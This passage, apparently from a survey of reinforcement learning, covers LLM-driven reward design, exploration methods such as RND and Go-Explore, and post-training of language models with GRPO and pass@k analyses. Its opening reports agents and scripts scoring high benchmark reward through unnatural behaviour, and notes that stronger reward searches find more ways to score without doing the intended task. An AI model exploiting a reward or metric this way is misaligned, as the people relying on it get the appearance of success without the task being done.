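Only two people rated the clips, and both knew the purpose of the study, although they didn't know which method had produced each clip. They agreed fairly well about completion (a correlation of 0.83) but less well about naturalness (0.54). The strongest evidence is independent of their ratings. The researchers wrote simple programs that made the humanoid hop while facing backwards or rock in place, and these earned about as much reward as the trained agents. The simulator also measured the force on the patient's arm. These examples show that the original rewards have serious gaps, but not how often a search will find them. Across all the tasks, 11 of the 75 clips with high completion ratings looked very unnatural.

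A model that watches videos can't reliably close these gaps. Pressure on an arm is hard to see, and for the assistive robots even human ratings of completion correlated at only 0.36 with the benchmark score. For poor agents, the model's ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as the human ratings, but for the best agents its average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. The model therefore seems to become less useful when the search has to choose between good rewards and very good ones.

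### How much of reward design is now automatic?

Searching for a reward that trains a good agent is now largely automatic. A language model can propose each reward R in the formula for the reward design problem, and a computer can test it, so an engineer no longer has to guess the weights. This improves on how most experts design rewards, and the resulting rewards beat theirs on many benchmarks. But the formula also contains the task metric F, which the search takes as given. A more powerful search will also find more ways to score well on F without doing what the designer wanted.

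Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, tried to automate this part too. Their system derives its own metrics from a written description of the task, and they report results comparable to or better than Eureka's. This saves work when the description is complete, but if it mentions the itch and not the pressure on the patient's arm, the language model has to guess what else matters, much as a human designer does. They also found that the average candidate reward fails, so a user has to run the search several times to find a good one.

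This much training is practical only in a fast simulator. In the 2026 benchmark, one search on a humanoid task took about 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor. A physical robot that takes 20 actions a second would need 23 days without a break to complete 40 training runs of a million steps each. A new learning algorithm may also require a new search, just as it may require retuning a reward written by hand.

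The search also depends on agents making some progress. If success is the only metric and no candidate reward leads to a success, every candidate scores zero and the search can't rank them. Detailed feedback helps, but it doesn't remove the need for exploration. In a basketball task, Lee and colleagues found that rewards for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it at the basket.

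## What shortens the search when the reward stays sparse?

A designer who can't find reliable hints to put in the reward can keep it sparse and change how the agent searches. For years, researchers tested such methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer collects keys and treasure in a maze of rooms with traps. To reach the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb up a third ladder. The player earns no points until reaching the key. Salimans and Chen (2018) report in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* that random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps.

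Standard algorithms train long enough to get past this point and typically score about 2,500, compared with 4,753 for an average human. The later rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player, which is too far for an agent that explores at random.

### Rewarding the agent for novelty

R-MAX and other systematic algorithms explore by treating anything unfamiliar as valuable. An exploration bonus brings this idea to neural networks. During training, the agent's reward at each step is

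r = e + i

where e is the game's own reward and i is a bonus for novelty. A simple choice for the bonus is 1/√n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to state s so far. The first visit to a state then earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. The designer doesn't need to know anything about the task, and the bonus fades as the agent becomes familiar with the environment.

Counting visits to each state works poorly when the state is a screen of pixels, because almost every screen is new and has a count of one. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a workaround from 2016 called pseudo-counts. A model estimates how likely each screen is, given the screens the agent has already seen, so a new screen that resembles old ones gets a higher count. An agent with a bonus based on pseudo-counts explored 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and scored 6,600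 points at best.

Surprise is another measure of novelty. A neural network learns to predict what the agent will see next, and the agent receives a bonus equal to the size of the network's error. The predictions are good in familiar places, so the agent gets little bonus for staying there.

This bonus has a well-known weakness called the noisy-TV problem. If the maze contains a television that switches at random between ten channels, the network can learn all ten pictures but can't predict which one comes next, so its error stays high however long the agent watches. Because the agent earns a reward for this error, it has no reason to leave.

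Burda and colleagues observed it in Montezuma's Revenge, although the game has no television. They had set the game to repeat the agent's previous action at random times, a common precaution against agents that memorise a fixed list of moves. The network therefore couldn't predict whether one more step would take an agent near the edge of a room into the next one. The agent went back and forth between two rooms and averaged 400 points, while an agent with no bonus averaged 2,497.

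Their own method, random network distillation (RND), uses a prediction problem in which each screen has one fixed answer. A neural network with random weights that never change turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens the agent has seen, and the second network's error is the bonus. Once the agent has watched enough television, the second network can reproduce the numbers for all ten pictures, and the bonus disappears. With real static, every frame is a new picture, so the bonus fades only if the second network generalises from one frame to the next.

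The RND agent averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, and the best version often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Even agents that received only the bonus consistently found more than half the rooms. But RND earned nothing in Pitfall!, an Atari game with even rarer rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments keep earning a bonus because they remain rare in the agent's experience.

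RND also fails when the agent has to give up a reward now to get further later. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To save two keys for the last two doors, the agent has to leave two easier doors shut, even though opening them would earn points immediately. The bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for those points, and the agent rarely completed the level.

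### Starting near the end of a demonstration

If someone has already solved the task once, the agent can start practising near the end of that solution. Salimans and Chen explain the advantage with a chain of n states. In each state, one action leads forward and the other sends the agent back to the beginning. Only the end of the chain gives a reward. An agent that acts at random needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 steps on average to reach the reward, or about 2.1 million for a chain of 20.

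Now suppose the agent starts one step from the end. It fails once on average before it finds the right action. It then starts two steps from the end, where it has to guess only one new action because it already knows the last one. If a single success is enough to learn an action, a start k steps from the end costs one wasted step on average, plus k steps for the successful attempt. The total for the whole chain is

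(1 + 1) + (2 + 1) + … + (n + 1) = n(n + 3)/2

This is 230 steps for a chain of 20 and 860 for a chain of 40. Random play from the beginning would need about 2.2 trillion steps for the longer chain. In Salimans and Chen's experiment with a standard learning algorithm, the number of steps also grew quadratically.

For Montezuma's Revenge, Salimans and Chen recorded one game of about 15 minutes, using a tool that let them rewind their mistakes, and scored 71,500 points. They started the agent near the end of this recording. Whenever at least 20% of its attempts did as well as the demonstration from that point on, they moved the start further back. The agent earned the game's points and nothing for imitation, so it could improve on the recording. It reached 74,500 points by picking up more diamonds, and it used a key that reappears after a while, which the researchers hadn't known about.

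Training took 128 graphics processors two weeks. When the game repeated actions at random, the agent's average score fell to about 10,000 points, so it had partly learned one route. The method failed in Gravitar and Pitfall!, where Salimans and Chen couldn't find settings that worked for the whole demonstration. It also requires a way to put the agent into any state from the recording. This is easy in an Atari emulator, but a robot can't start an attempt with a ball already in mid-air.

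*Backplay* (Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues, 2018) tested starting episodes late in a demonstration, both in large grid worlds and in the four-player game Pommerman. It reports that this method compares well with reward shaping and with imitating the demonstration. Imitation doesn't require resetting the environment to states from the demonstration, but it usually takes many good demonstrations. For language models, a partial solution to a problem can serve as the late starting point.

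### Returning before exploring

Go-Explore, the method that Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, introduced, finds its own demonstrations. They argue that earlier agents lost track of promising places, and that they often failed to get back to those places because they kept exploring on the way, like the Q-learner on Guo and Brunskill's chain. Go-Explore separates returning from exploring:

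1. Choose a state from an archive of places the agent has already reached, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to that state without exploring, for example by loading a saved copy of the game.
3. Explore from there with up to 100 random actions.
4. Add any new states to the archive, together with the actions that led to them. If a state is already there, keep the better route.

The program keeps the archive manageable by shrinking each screen to a coarse grey image and grouping screens that then look the same into one cell. This search produces lists of actions that work only if the game behaves exactly as before, so in a second phase the researchers trained a neural network on the best lists with a version of Salimans and Chen's method.

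The resulting agent averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method under comparable conditions. In Pitfall!, where earlier methods had scored no points under those conditions, it averaged 6,954, slightly more than an average human.

The choice of cells greatly affected the score. Ecoffet and colleagues also tried cells that recorded the room, the agent's position, the level and the keys it held. With these cells, and a preference for those with unexplored neighbours, the agent averaged 1.7 million points, above the human world record of 1.2 million. Another version, which couldn't load saved games and had to use a learned policy to return to each cell, still averaged 97,728 points.

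All the scores below come from tests in which the game repeated actions at random.

| Method | Extra help | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for prediction error | None | 400 |
| No bonus | None | 2,497 |
| RND | None | 8,152 |
| Salimans and Chen | One demonstration, resets | about 10,000 |
| Go-Explore | Resets | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore with a learned return policy | Knowledge of the game | 97,728 |
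| Go-Explore | Resets, knowledge of the game | 1,731,645 |

The largest gains in the table came from access to the simulator and from a better description of the state. The training budgets differed, so the table is only a rough guide to how much each kind of help improves results.

Ecoffet and colleagues also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The arm received a reward only when the object was on the correct shelf. Neither PPO nor an agent with a count-based bonus and the same cells as Go-Explore earned any reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore learned to put the object there in 99% of trials.

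The designers built the cells for this task from the position of the gripper, its contact with the object, and the positions of the doors and latches. A handwritten reward would use the same kind of knowledge, but a mistake in the cells does less harm because it can slow or stop the search without changing which outcome earns the reward.

### Treating a failure as a success at something else

An attempt that misses its goal still shows how to reach the place where it ended. *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) describes hindsight experience replay, a method that uses this information and that Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017. The program stores each attempt with its goal. It then makes copies of the attempt, replaces the goal in each copy with a state the agent reached later in the attempt, and recalculates the reward.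 The agent trains on both the originals and the copies.

If the agent has to set the 40 light switches from earlier to one particular pattern, a random try succeeds about once in 1.1 trillion. But every attempt ends in some pattern, so training can count it as a success at reaching that pattern. A neural network that receives the goal as an input can learn from these successes to flip whichever switches differ from the goal, which also works for the pattern the designer wanted. A table of values would gain almost nothing because it treats each of the 1.1 trillion goals as a separate problem.

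The method requires the designer to describe the goal as a state the agent could reach, and to provide a rule that checks whether the agent has reached any given state of that kind. It also depends on what the agent happens to achieve. For example, a robot arm that never touches a cup only collects successes in which the cup stays where it was.

Luck can make the relabelled data misleading. Suppose an agent plays a slot machine 1,000 times and wins the jackpot once. If the program relabels each attempt with its own outcome, the only attempt with "jackpot" as its goal is the one that won, so pulling the lever looks like a reliable way to win. *ARCHER* (2018) compares this bias in *Hindsight Experience Replay* to hindsight bias, people's tendency to overestimate how likely an outcome was once they know it. The paper proposes changes to the rewards to counter the method's bias.

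### Making the task shorter

Hierarchical reinforcement learning lets the agent choose among skills, each of which takes several steps. The combination lock with 20 choices and four options for each has 1.1 trillion possible sequences. With four skills of five steps each, the agent would make only four choices, which leaves 4⁴ = 256 sequences to try. One of those sequences must be the right combination, so either the designer must supply suitable skills or the agent must learn them.

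A shorter horizon can help even when the agent has nothing left to explore. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained agents on fixed datasets of up to a billion steps, about 1,000 times more than usual. In simulation, the agents had to move eight cubes to given positions, solve two button puzzles with a robot arm, and walk a humanoid through a large maze. The data came from scripts that moved cubes, pressed buttons or walked to places at random. The researchers gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images and checked that the data covered the necessary behaviour.

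The standard methods still failed to master any of the tasks with the most data, and networks up to 35 times larger didn't solve the problem. Park and colleagues attribute this to the way errors build up. Q-learning updates each estimate from the estimate for the next state, so a mistake near the goal spreads back through all the earlier states. If each update adds an error of 0.01, the total after 1,000 steps is 10. An n-step method adds up the rewards for n steps before it uses an estimate:

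rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ × (estimate for the state n steps later)

With n at 25, the same 1,000 steps require only 40 updates in a row, and the total error is 0.4.

They tested this explanation on combination locks with 256 to 4,096 positions. The data contained every action in every position equally often, so the agent didn't need to explore. As the locks got longer, one-step Q-learning still got worse faster than a 64-step version, and its estimates were less accurate the further a position was from the end.

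Park and colleagues also had the agent aim for nearer goals. In their method, SHARSA, one network proposes 32 subgoals 25 or 50 steps ahead, the method picks the one with the highest estimated value, and another network chooses the individual actions to reach it. A version called double SHARSA also uses value estimates to select those actions. The table gives success rates with a billion steps of data, or 100 million for the maze.

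| Task | Standard one-step method | Same method with n steps | Double SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle with 20 buttons | 16% | 71% | 98% |
| Puzzle with 24 buttons | 16% | 36% | 72% |
| Humanoid maze | 36% | 91% | 68% |
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 16% |

The improvements are large, but no method was best everywhere. On the cube task, the highest success rate with a billion steps of data was 27%, from a method that imitated the data at two levels without value estimates. More data didn't always help, and SHARSA's success rate on the cube task fell from 36% with 100 million steps to 21% with a billion. The n-step methods also assume that short stretches of the data are close to optimal, which is more plausible for data from a script that places cubes competently than for data from a beginner's first attempts.

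As in Berseth's experiments, better exploration alone would not have been enough, because the agents already had examples of the behaviour they needed.

### Practising inside a learned model

AlphaZero could plan ahead because it had the exact rules of Go. An agent without such rules can learn a world model, which is a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action, and practise inside it. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, introduced DreamerV3, which trains three networks at the same time:

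- The world model compresses each observation into a short description and predicts the next description and reward. It also learns to reconstruct the original observation.
- The critic estimates the return from each predicted state.
- The actor chooses actions, and learns from imagined sequences that start from real experience and use predictions for what follows.

DreamerV3's imagined sequences cover only 16 steps, which limits how far the world model's errors can build up, and the critic estimates the rewards beyond that point. The world model can learn from every observation, even when the agent hasn't received any reward. In tests on 14 tasks, DreamerV3's performance depended mainly on this learning, whereas many earlier algorithms relied on rewards and value estimates alone.

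In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on collecting a diamond in Minecraft, where each episode takes place in a new randomly generated world. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. Every agent they trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, about 58 days of play, without learning from human recordings. Training took nine days on one graphics processor. An earlier system, VPT, used recordings of human players and 720 graphics processors for nine days.

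The reward in this task was sparse, but the agent earned one for each of twelve items on the way, from the first log to the diamond. These intermediate rewards were essential because DreamerV3 used a discount factor of 0.997. A reward 1,000 steps away counted for about 5% of its value, and one 24,000 steps away for practically nothing. The designers therefore provided the order of the steps, but the agent had to learn how to carry them out. They also made blocks easier to break, because an agent that chooses its actions partly at random rarely holds a key down long enough to break one.

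An agent that finds a diamond during training may not find one reliably. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that DreamerV3 solves the task only occasionally and suggests that weak long-term memory may be one reason. This is compatible with the result from Hafner and colleagues, who counted the agents that had found at least one diamond.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents a successor, Dreamer 4, which learned the diamond task from a fixed dataset without playing the game during training. It used the same raw images and mouse and keyboard actions as a human player, and had to craft items through the game's menus. It first learned to predict and imitate the recorded play, then improved its policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model. Half of its training data came from sequences that completed one of the tasks on the way to the diamond, so the recordings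 showed it much of what DreamerV3 had to discover by exploring.

This approach is attractive for physical robots, where a half-trained policy can cause damage and someone has to reset the scene after each attempt. But a world model's predictions are unsupported in situations missing from its data. If nobody has recorded how to open a particular latch, practice inside the model may teach the robot a movement that works in the model but not on the real latch.

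## Does starting from a pretrained language model solve the exploration problem?

Most of the agents described so far began by acting at random. A pretrained language model starts from a much better policy, because it has already learned to predict how an enormous amount of human text continues. Developers then improve this base model with reinforcement learning. Starting from a pretrained model removes most of the exploration problem for tasks that the base model sometimes gets right, but the problem remains for tasks that it almost never gets right.

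### How the base model narrows the search

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats each token as an action and the prompt plus everything written so far as the state. The reward is usually 1 if a verifier (a program that checks answers) accepts the finished text and 0 otherwise.

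With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 1,000 tokens. Each answer leads to a different state because the state contains the whole text. Laidlaw and colleagues used tasks with this structure to prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm does much better than trying half the possible sequences.

The base model makes the search feasible by giving almost all its probability to a tiny fraction of possible texts. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that late in pretraining each token carries about 3 bits of new information, equivalent to a choice between eight equally likely options. That still leaves about 10⁹⁰³ plausible texts of 1,000 tokens, but the model doesn't have to try them all, because many different texts contain a correct solution. The number of attempts it needs depends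 on the combined probability of those texts. If that is 1%, the model needs 100 attempts on average to find a correct solution, however long the texts are.

A pretrained model's chance of solving a long task can still be very small. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, 12% of attempts succeed. With 100 steps, only about one attempt in 38,000 does.

### Coverage and the cost of lacking it

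Coverage is how much probability the base model already gives to good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with a coefficient:

C = the largest value of π\*(y | x) / π_base(y | x), over all prompts x and answers y

Here π_base(y | x) is the probability that the base model answers prompt x with y, and π\* is the best policy. C is roughly the number of answers one has to draw from the base model to get a good one by chance, so a low C means good coverage. If the best policy writes a certain proof half the time and the base model writes it once in 10,000 attempts, C is at least 5,000.

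"Best" has a particular meaning in this definition. π\* maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, so it gives up some reward to stay close to where it started. Foster and colleagues proved that, when rewards differ by at most 1, any learning algorithm must do one of two things in the worst case. Either it asks for the reward of at least an eighth of all possible answers, or the number of answers it generates is at least of the order of

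min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C}

where d is the number of features that describe an answer. With β at 0.05 and at least 8,000 features, this comes to about 22,000 or C, whichever is smaller.

The second term appears because the penalty limits how far π\* can move from the base model. An answer can be at most exp(1/β) times as likely under π\* as under the base model, which is about 485 million times when β is 0.05. An answer with a one-in-a-trillion chance under the base model therefore has at most a one-in-2,000 chance under π\*. A stronger penalty reduces the amount of search needed partly by keeping rare answers unlikely.

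In the proof, only one of many answers is good, and the learner doesn't know which. It can find the good answer by drawing about C answers from the base model. Otherwise it has to try different settings of the policy until one favours that answer, and the number of settings grows exponentially with d.

The theorem assumes that the learner can draw answers from a model and see their features, but can't inspect the model in other ways. It also assumes that every policy the learner considers multiplies the base model's probabilities by the exponential of a weighted sum of features, and that π\* is one of these policies. This describes a language model in which training changes only the last layer. The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't prove that a particular model with poor coverage needs that many attempts on a particular problem.

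Within the same framework, good coverage is enough for efficient learning. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm for which the computation needed grows only polynomially with C. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) helps explain why base models often have good coverage. It proves that next-token prediction tends to improve coverage faster than it reduces the prediction error that developers usually monitor.

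More informative rewards reduce the coverage a model needs. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) studies a model rewarded only for a completely correct answer. If the base model gives that answer with probability α, the number of training iterations in the guarantee grows in proportion to 1/α. With a reward for each correct step, the number of iterations depends on the chance of getting single steps right and grows only in proportion to the number of steps, as in the example of the 20-character password with a hint after each character.

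Good initial coverage can also disappear during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a case in which C starts at 6 or less, but coverage deteriorates even as the reward rises. Getting within ε of the best result then takes a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε, with or without a penalty for moving away from the base model.

### What happens when every attempt fails

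GRPO, one of the two most common algorithms for this kind of training, has the model make a group of attempts at the same problem. It then makes the tokens in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse ones less likely. The learning signal for attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Some versions leave out the division. If two attempts out of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so before the division the signal is 0.75 for each correct attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every reward equals the average, so every signal is 0 and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

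A model that solves a problem 30% of the time succeeds at least once in 94% of groups of eight attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, it succeeds at least once in only 0.8% of groups, or about one in 125, and it learns nothing from the other 124 because every attempt in them fails. In the combination lock, a learner with a memory could rule out one wrong choice after each failure, but a model trained with GRPO is just as likely to repeat its mistakes after a group of failures as before.

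A pretrained model often fails every attempt at a problem. In *POPE*, researchers gave a model with 4 billion parameters 32 attempts at each problem in DAPO-MATH-17K, a standard set of maths problems for training. It solved fewer than half of the problems. Many training systems discard the unsolved ones to save computing time.

The researchers then collected 256 problems on which the model had failed 128 times in a row and tried the usual remedies. One was looser clipping, which lets a single update change a token's probability more, so that a rare success can have a larger effect. It did no better than the bonuses for varied word choices described earlier, and it made the model's output more random.

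They also trained the model on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. This objective should encourage varied approaches, but it can't produce a first success on a problem where every attempt fails. It also narrows the difference in reward between correct and incorrect attempts, and larger values of k gave worse results.

Adding easy problems was no better. The model mostly got better at the easy ones, which slowed its progress on the rest, whereas a person might learn techniques on easy problems and apply them to hard ones. The same network handles all the problems, so an update that helps with some can interfere with others.

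### Starting from part of a human solution

In the method that worked, the model received the opening of a human solution and an instruction to continue from there, which resembles starting an Atari game near the end of a demonstration. For each problem, the researchers chose the shortest opening from which the base model succeeded at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. They trained on equal numbers of problems with and without an opening, and based the reward only on the model's final answer.

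The table gives success rates on the hard problems, always without the human opening. Before training, pass@1 was 0.6% and pass@16 was 7.4%.

| Training problems | Ordinary training: pass@1 / pass@16 | With human openings: pass@1 / pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% / 32.9% | 15.5% / 42.5% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% / 23.8% | 14.3% / 38.9% |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.2% / 25.1% | 14.0% / 36.4% |

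The starting success rates are above zero even though the model had failed every problem 128 times. A model with a 0.6% chance of success per attempt fails 128 times in a row about half the time, so the model could solve some of these problems, but only rarely. This also explains how ordinary training on the hard problems alone could make progress.

The openings helped most when the training set included many easy problems, as real training sets do. But this advantage was measured on problems the model had trained on, and it was smaller on new ones. With about 1,000 easy problems in the training set, the openings raised pass@1 from 61.9% to 62.0% on AIME 2025, a maths competition, and from 37.0% to 40.5% on HMMT 2025, a harder one. The base model scored 48.1% and 29.1%, so most of the improvement on competition problems came from ordinary training.

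Practicing on problems with an opening, the first steps of a solution, also helps the model on problems without one. *POPE* explains that the model often goes back over the steps it was given, so it also learns to continue from points it could have reached by itself. When the researchers tested this by telling the model not to repeat any of the given steps, it did better on problems with an opening and worse on problems without one, as the explanation predicts. Training the model to imitate the full human solutions did much worse, with pass@1 at 2.0% on the hard problems and 33.9% on AIME 2025.

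### Easier questions and better instructions

Human solutions aren't always available. *Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) instead used a language model to rewrite problems that a model had failed 64 times in a row. The easiest version offers four possible answers, the next offers ten, and a third shows part of the answer, such as "1\_ \_" for 101. When a model gets at least half its attempts at a problem right, it moves to a harder version, until it reaches the original question.

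Accuracy on the four-option versions was 33.8%, compared with 25% for random guessing. If the model either solved a problem or guessed, about two thirds of its correct answers were lucky, so many rewards reinforced reasoning that hadn't led to the answer. That may be why models learned more from harder formats. In a preliminary test, Chen and colleagues trained models on their own correct answers to each version and then gave them the original questions. Accuracy was 11.1% after training with four options, 15.5% with ten and 18.9% with partly hidden answers. Some of this accuracy could come from memory, since the models had practised on the same problems.

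The full method raised accuracy on the original hard problems by 10.1 percentage points for one small model and 8.6 for another. Across six benchmarks, it beat the next-best method by an average of 4.7 and 3.2 points, respectively. The benchmark gains are better evidence that the models had learned something they could apply to other problems.

Changing the instruction can also produce a first success. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (Jiang, Marangola and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies robot policies that follow written instructions. When told to "close the microwave", a simulated robot picked up a mug. A second model, which can interpret video, analysed the failed attempts and suggested "push on the microwave door until it shuts". With this instruction, the same policy sometimes closed the door without further training. Reinforcement learning then made this behaviour more reliable and transferred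 it to the original instruction.

On one task where both methods initially failed every attempt, this approach reached 82% success after 120 training steps, while standard training stayed at zero. Random rewordings helped no more than ordinary random actions, so the feedback from failed attempts was essential. The results were weaker for language models. On programming problems, the method learned faster at first but standard training finished ahead, and on AIME 2026 the two tied. Jiang and colleagues point out that a new instruction can only bring out movements the robot's policy can already make.

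### Does training create abilities or sharpen existing ones?

All these methods look for successes that the model can already produce under some conditions. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that such training in general makes a model more likely to find solutions that its base model could already find, but doesn't teach it new ways of reasoning. Researchers often call this effect sharpening.

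Their evidence is pass@k at large k. For a problem that a model solves with probability p per attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After training, the model solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, although it can solve fewer problems.

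Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. This held in maths, programming and visual reasoning, and for several families of models. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. The researchers also checked that the base models weren't just guessing. One base model got the right answer to 25 of the hardest questions in a set of school maths problems, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was valid. Training on solutions written by a stronger model did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

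The opposing case comes from work on prolonged training, such as the 2025 paper on ProRL. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), this work argues that longer reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve and keeps the trained model ahead of the base model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report on prolonged training of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, gives gains of 14.7% in maths and 54.8% in logic puzzles. These gains don't settle the question by themselves because they don't measure pass@k at large k. One technique in the report was to periodically replace the reference model in the penalty with a more recent version, which lets the policy move further from the base model than a fixed reference would.

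*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the limit can move. The researchers tested five models on three maths benchmarks. Ordinary training lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, which agrees with Yue and colleagues. They then selected 20 problems at the edge of what each model could solve, trained it on a stronger model's solutions to them, and continued with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models. The new solutions came partly from the stronger model, so the result shows that reinforcement learning can build on a little outside help, but not that it can find every solution alone.

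Ordinary training sometimes raises pass@k too. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training on school maths. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. By Yue and colleagues' test, this is a small expansion, but Bangera and Gupta interpret it as sharpening because the base model could already solve nearly all the problems. They also trained simple classifiers to detect reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity, which worked about equally well at every stage. Training therefore didn't seem to make the internal representation of mistakes clearer, at least in this one small model.

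The two sides disagree partly about what counts as an ability. With enough attempts, even random typing would solve every problem, so pass@k measures ability only relative to a chosen number of attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and choose numbers that people could realistically run, such as 128 or 1,024. Within such a limit, training can bring a new solution within reach by making the model more reliable at choices it could already make. Suppose a proof depends on 20 choices and the base model gets each right half the time. It succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training raises each choice to 95%, it succeeds 36% of the time.

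Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that a few token choices account for most of the improvement. They compared a base model with 4 billion parameters and its trained version on 120 AIME problems, where training had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write each answer but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised pass@1 to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright" alone recovered 35% of the gain.

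The result also counts against the simplest version of the sharpening theory. Zhang and colleagues tried making the base model's likely answers even more likely without training, but this didn't consistently improve results on AIME. The useful choices were ones to which the base model didn't usually assign the highest probability. The two models combined also reached a pass@256 of 67.5%, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone, so some of the variety that training had removed was compatible with high accuracy.

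Model size may also matter. *LUMOS* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning builds real reasoning ability in a model with 7 billion parameters but mainly makes successful answers more frequent in one with 32 billion. The evidence is indirect, since the paper infers this from reinforcement learning's advantage over training on worked examples, which was smaller in the larger model.

Together, the experiments suggest that short training on problems a model occasionally solves mainly makes it solve them more often, and can make it lose other solutions. The model becomes able to solve more problems when longer training, a partial solution or a teacher leads to successes on problems at the limit of its ability.

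### How much can one success or failure teach?

A single reward of 0 or 1 contains very little information. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) measures it with the standard formula for the entropy of a yes/no outcome, where p is the success rate:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Success rate | Information per attempt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 25% | 0.81 bits |
| 12.5% | 0.54 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits |

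A learner gets the most information from an attempt when success and failure are equally likely. The essay *bits per sample* uses this to explain why self-play works. An opponent of equal strength keeps the win rate near 50%, so each game provides close to one bit.

The attempts can be very long. Oxford AIGI estimated in 2025 that a reasoning problem took more than 10,000 tokens, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that would take a person an hour or more, it assumed about a million tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. Pretraining gives 3 bits per token, which is at least 30,000 times the first figure and 3 million times the second.

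The gap is just as large for a single guess when the model is weak. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in 100,000, seeing that word provides 16.6 bits of information. A reward for guessing it provides about 0.0002 bits on average, because the guess is almost certain to be wrong and confirming this adds little information.

Models trained with reinforcement learning have improved quickly, although these figures seem to imply that it will achieve little. The Oxford essay notes their success at the International Mathematical Olympiad and at demanding programming tasks. It also stresses that its figures are upper limits on the amount of information, and that information may differ in value. It suggests that the drawback will probably be narrower abilities, concentrated on the tasks developers choose to train on.

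*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, reports that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps. Its explanation is that every bit of the reward concerns success at the task, whereas most of the information in pretraining concerns details such as the exact wording of a sentence. If the amount of information were decisive, training a model to imitate its own successful attempts token by token should work far better than reinforcement learning, but in practice it works less well.

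A few bits of information can be enough when the base model is already close to the desired behavior. Picking out an answer that the model gives 0.1% of the time takes about ten bits, while learning a language from nothing takes far more. This is why reinforcement learning on a language model depends so heavily on the base model, and why agents that started from nothing needed so much experience to learn Atari games.

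### What developers disclose

Developers therefore address much of the exploration problem before reinforcement learning begins. The same essay describes "mid-training", in which they continue pretraining on examples that resemble the intended tasks until the model succeeds often enough to learn from rewards. Web text contains few examples of someone working through a long task with software tools, so developers have to collect or create them. They apply their knowledge of the task by choosing data instead of by adding hints to the reward.

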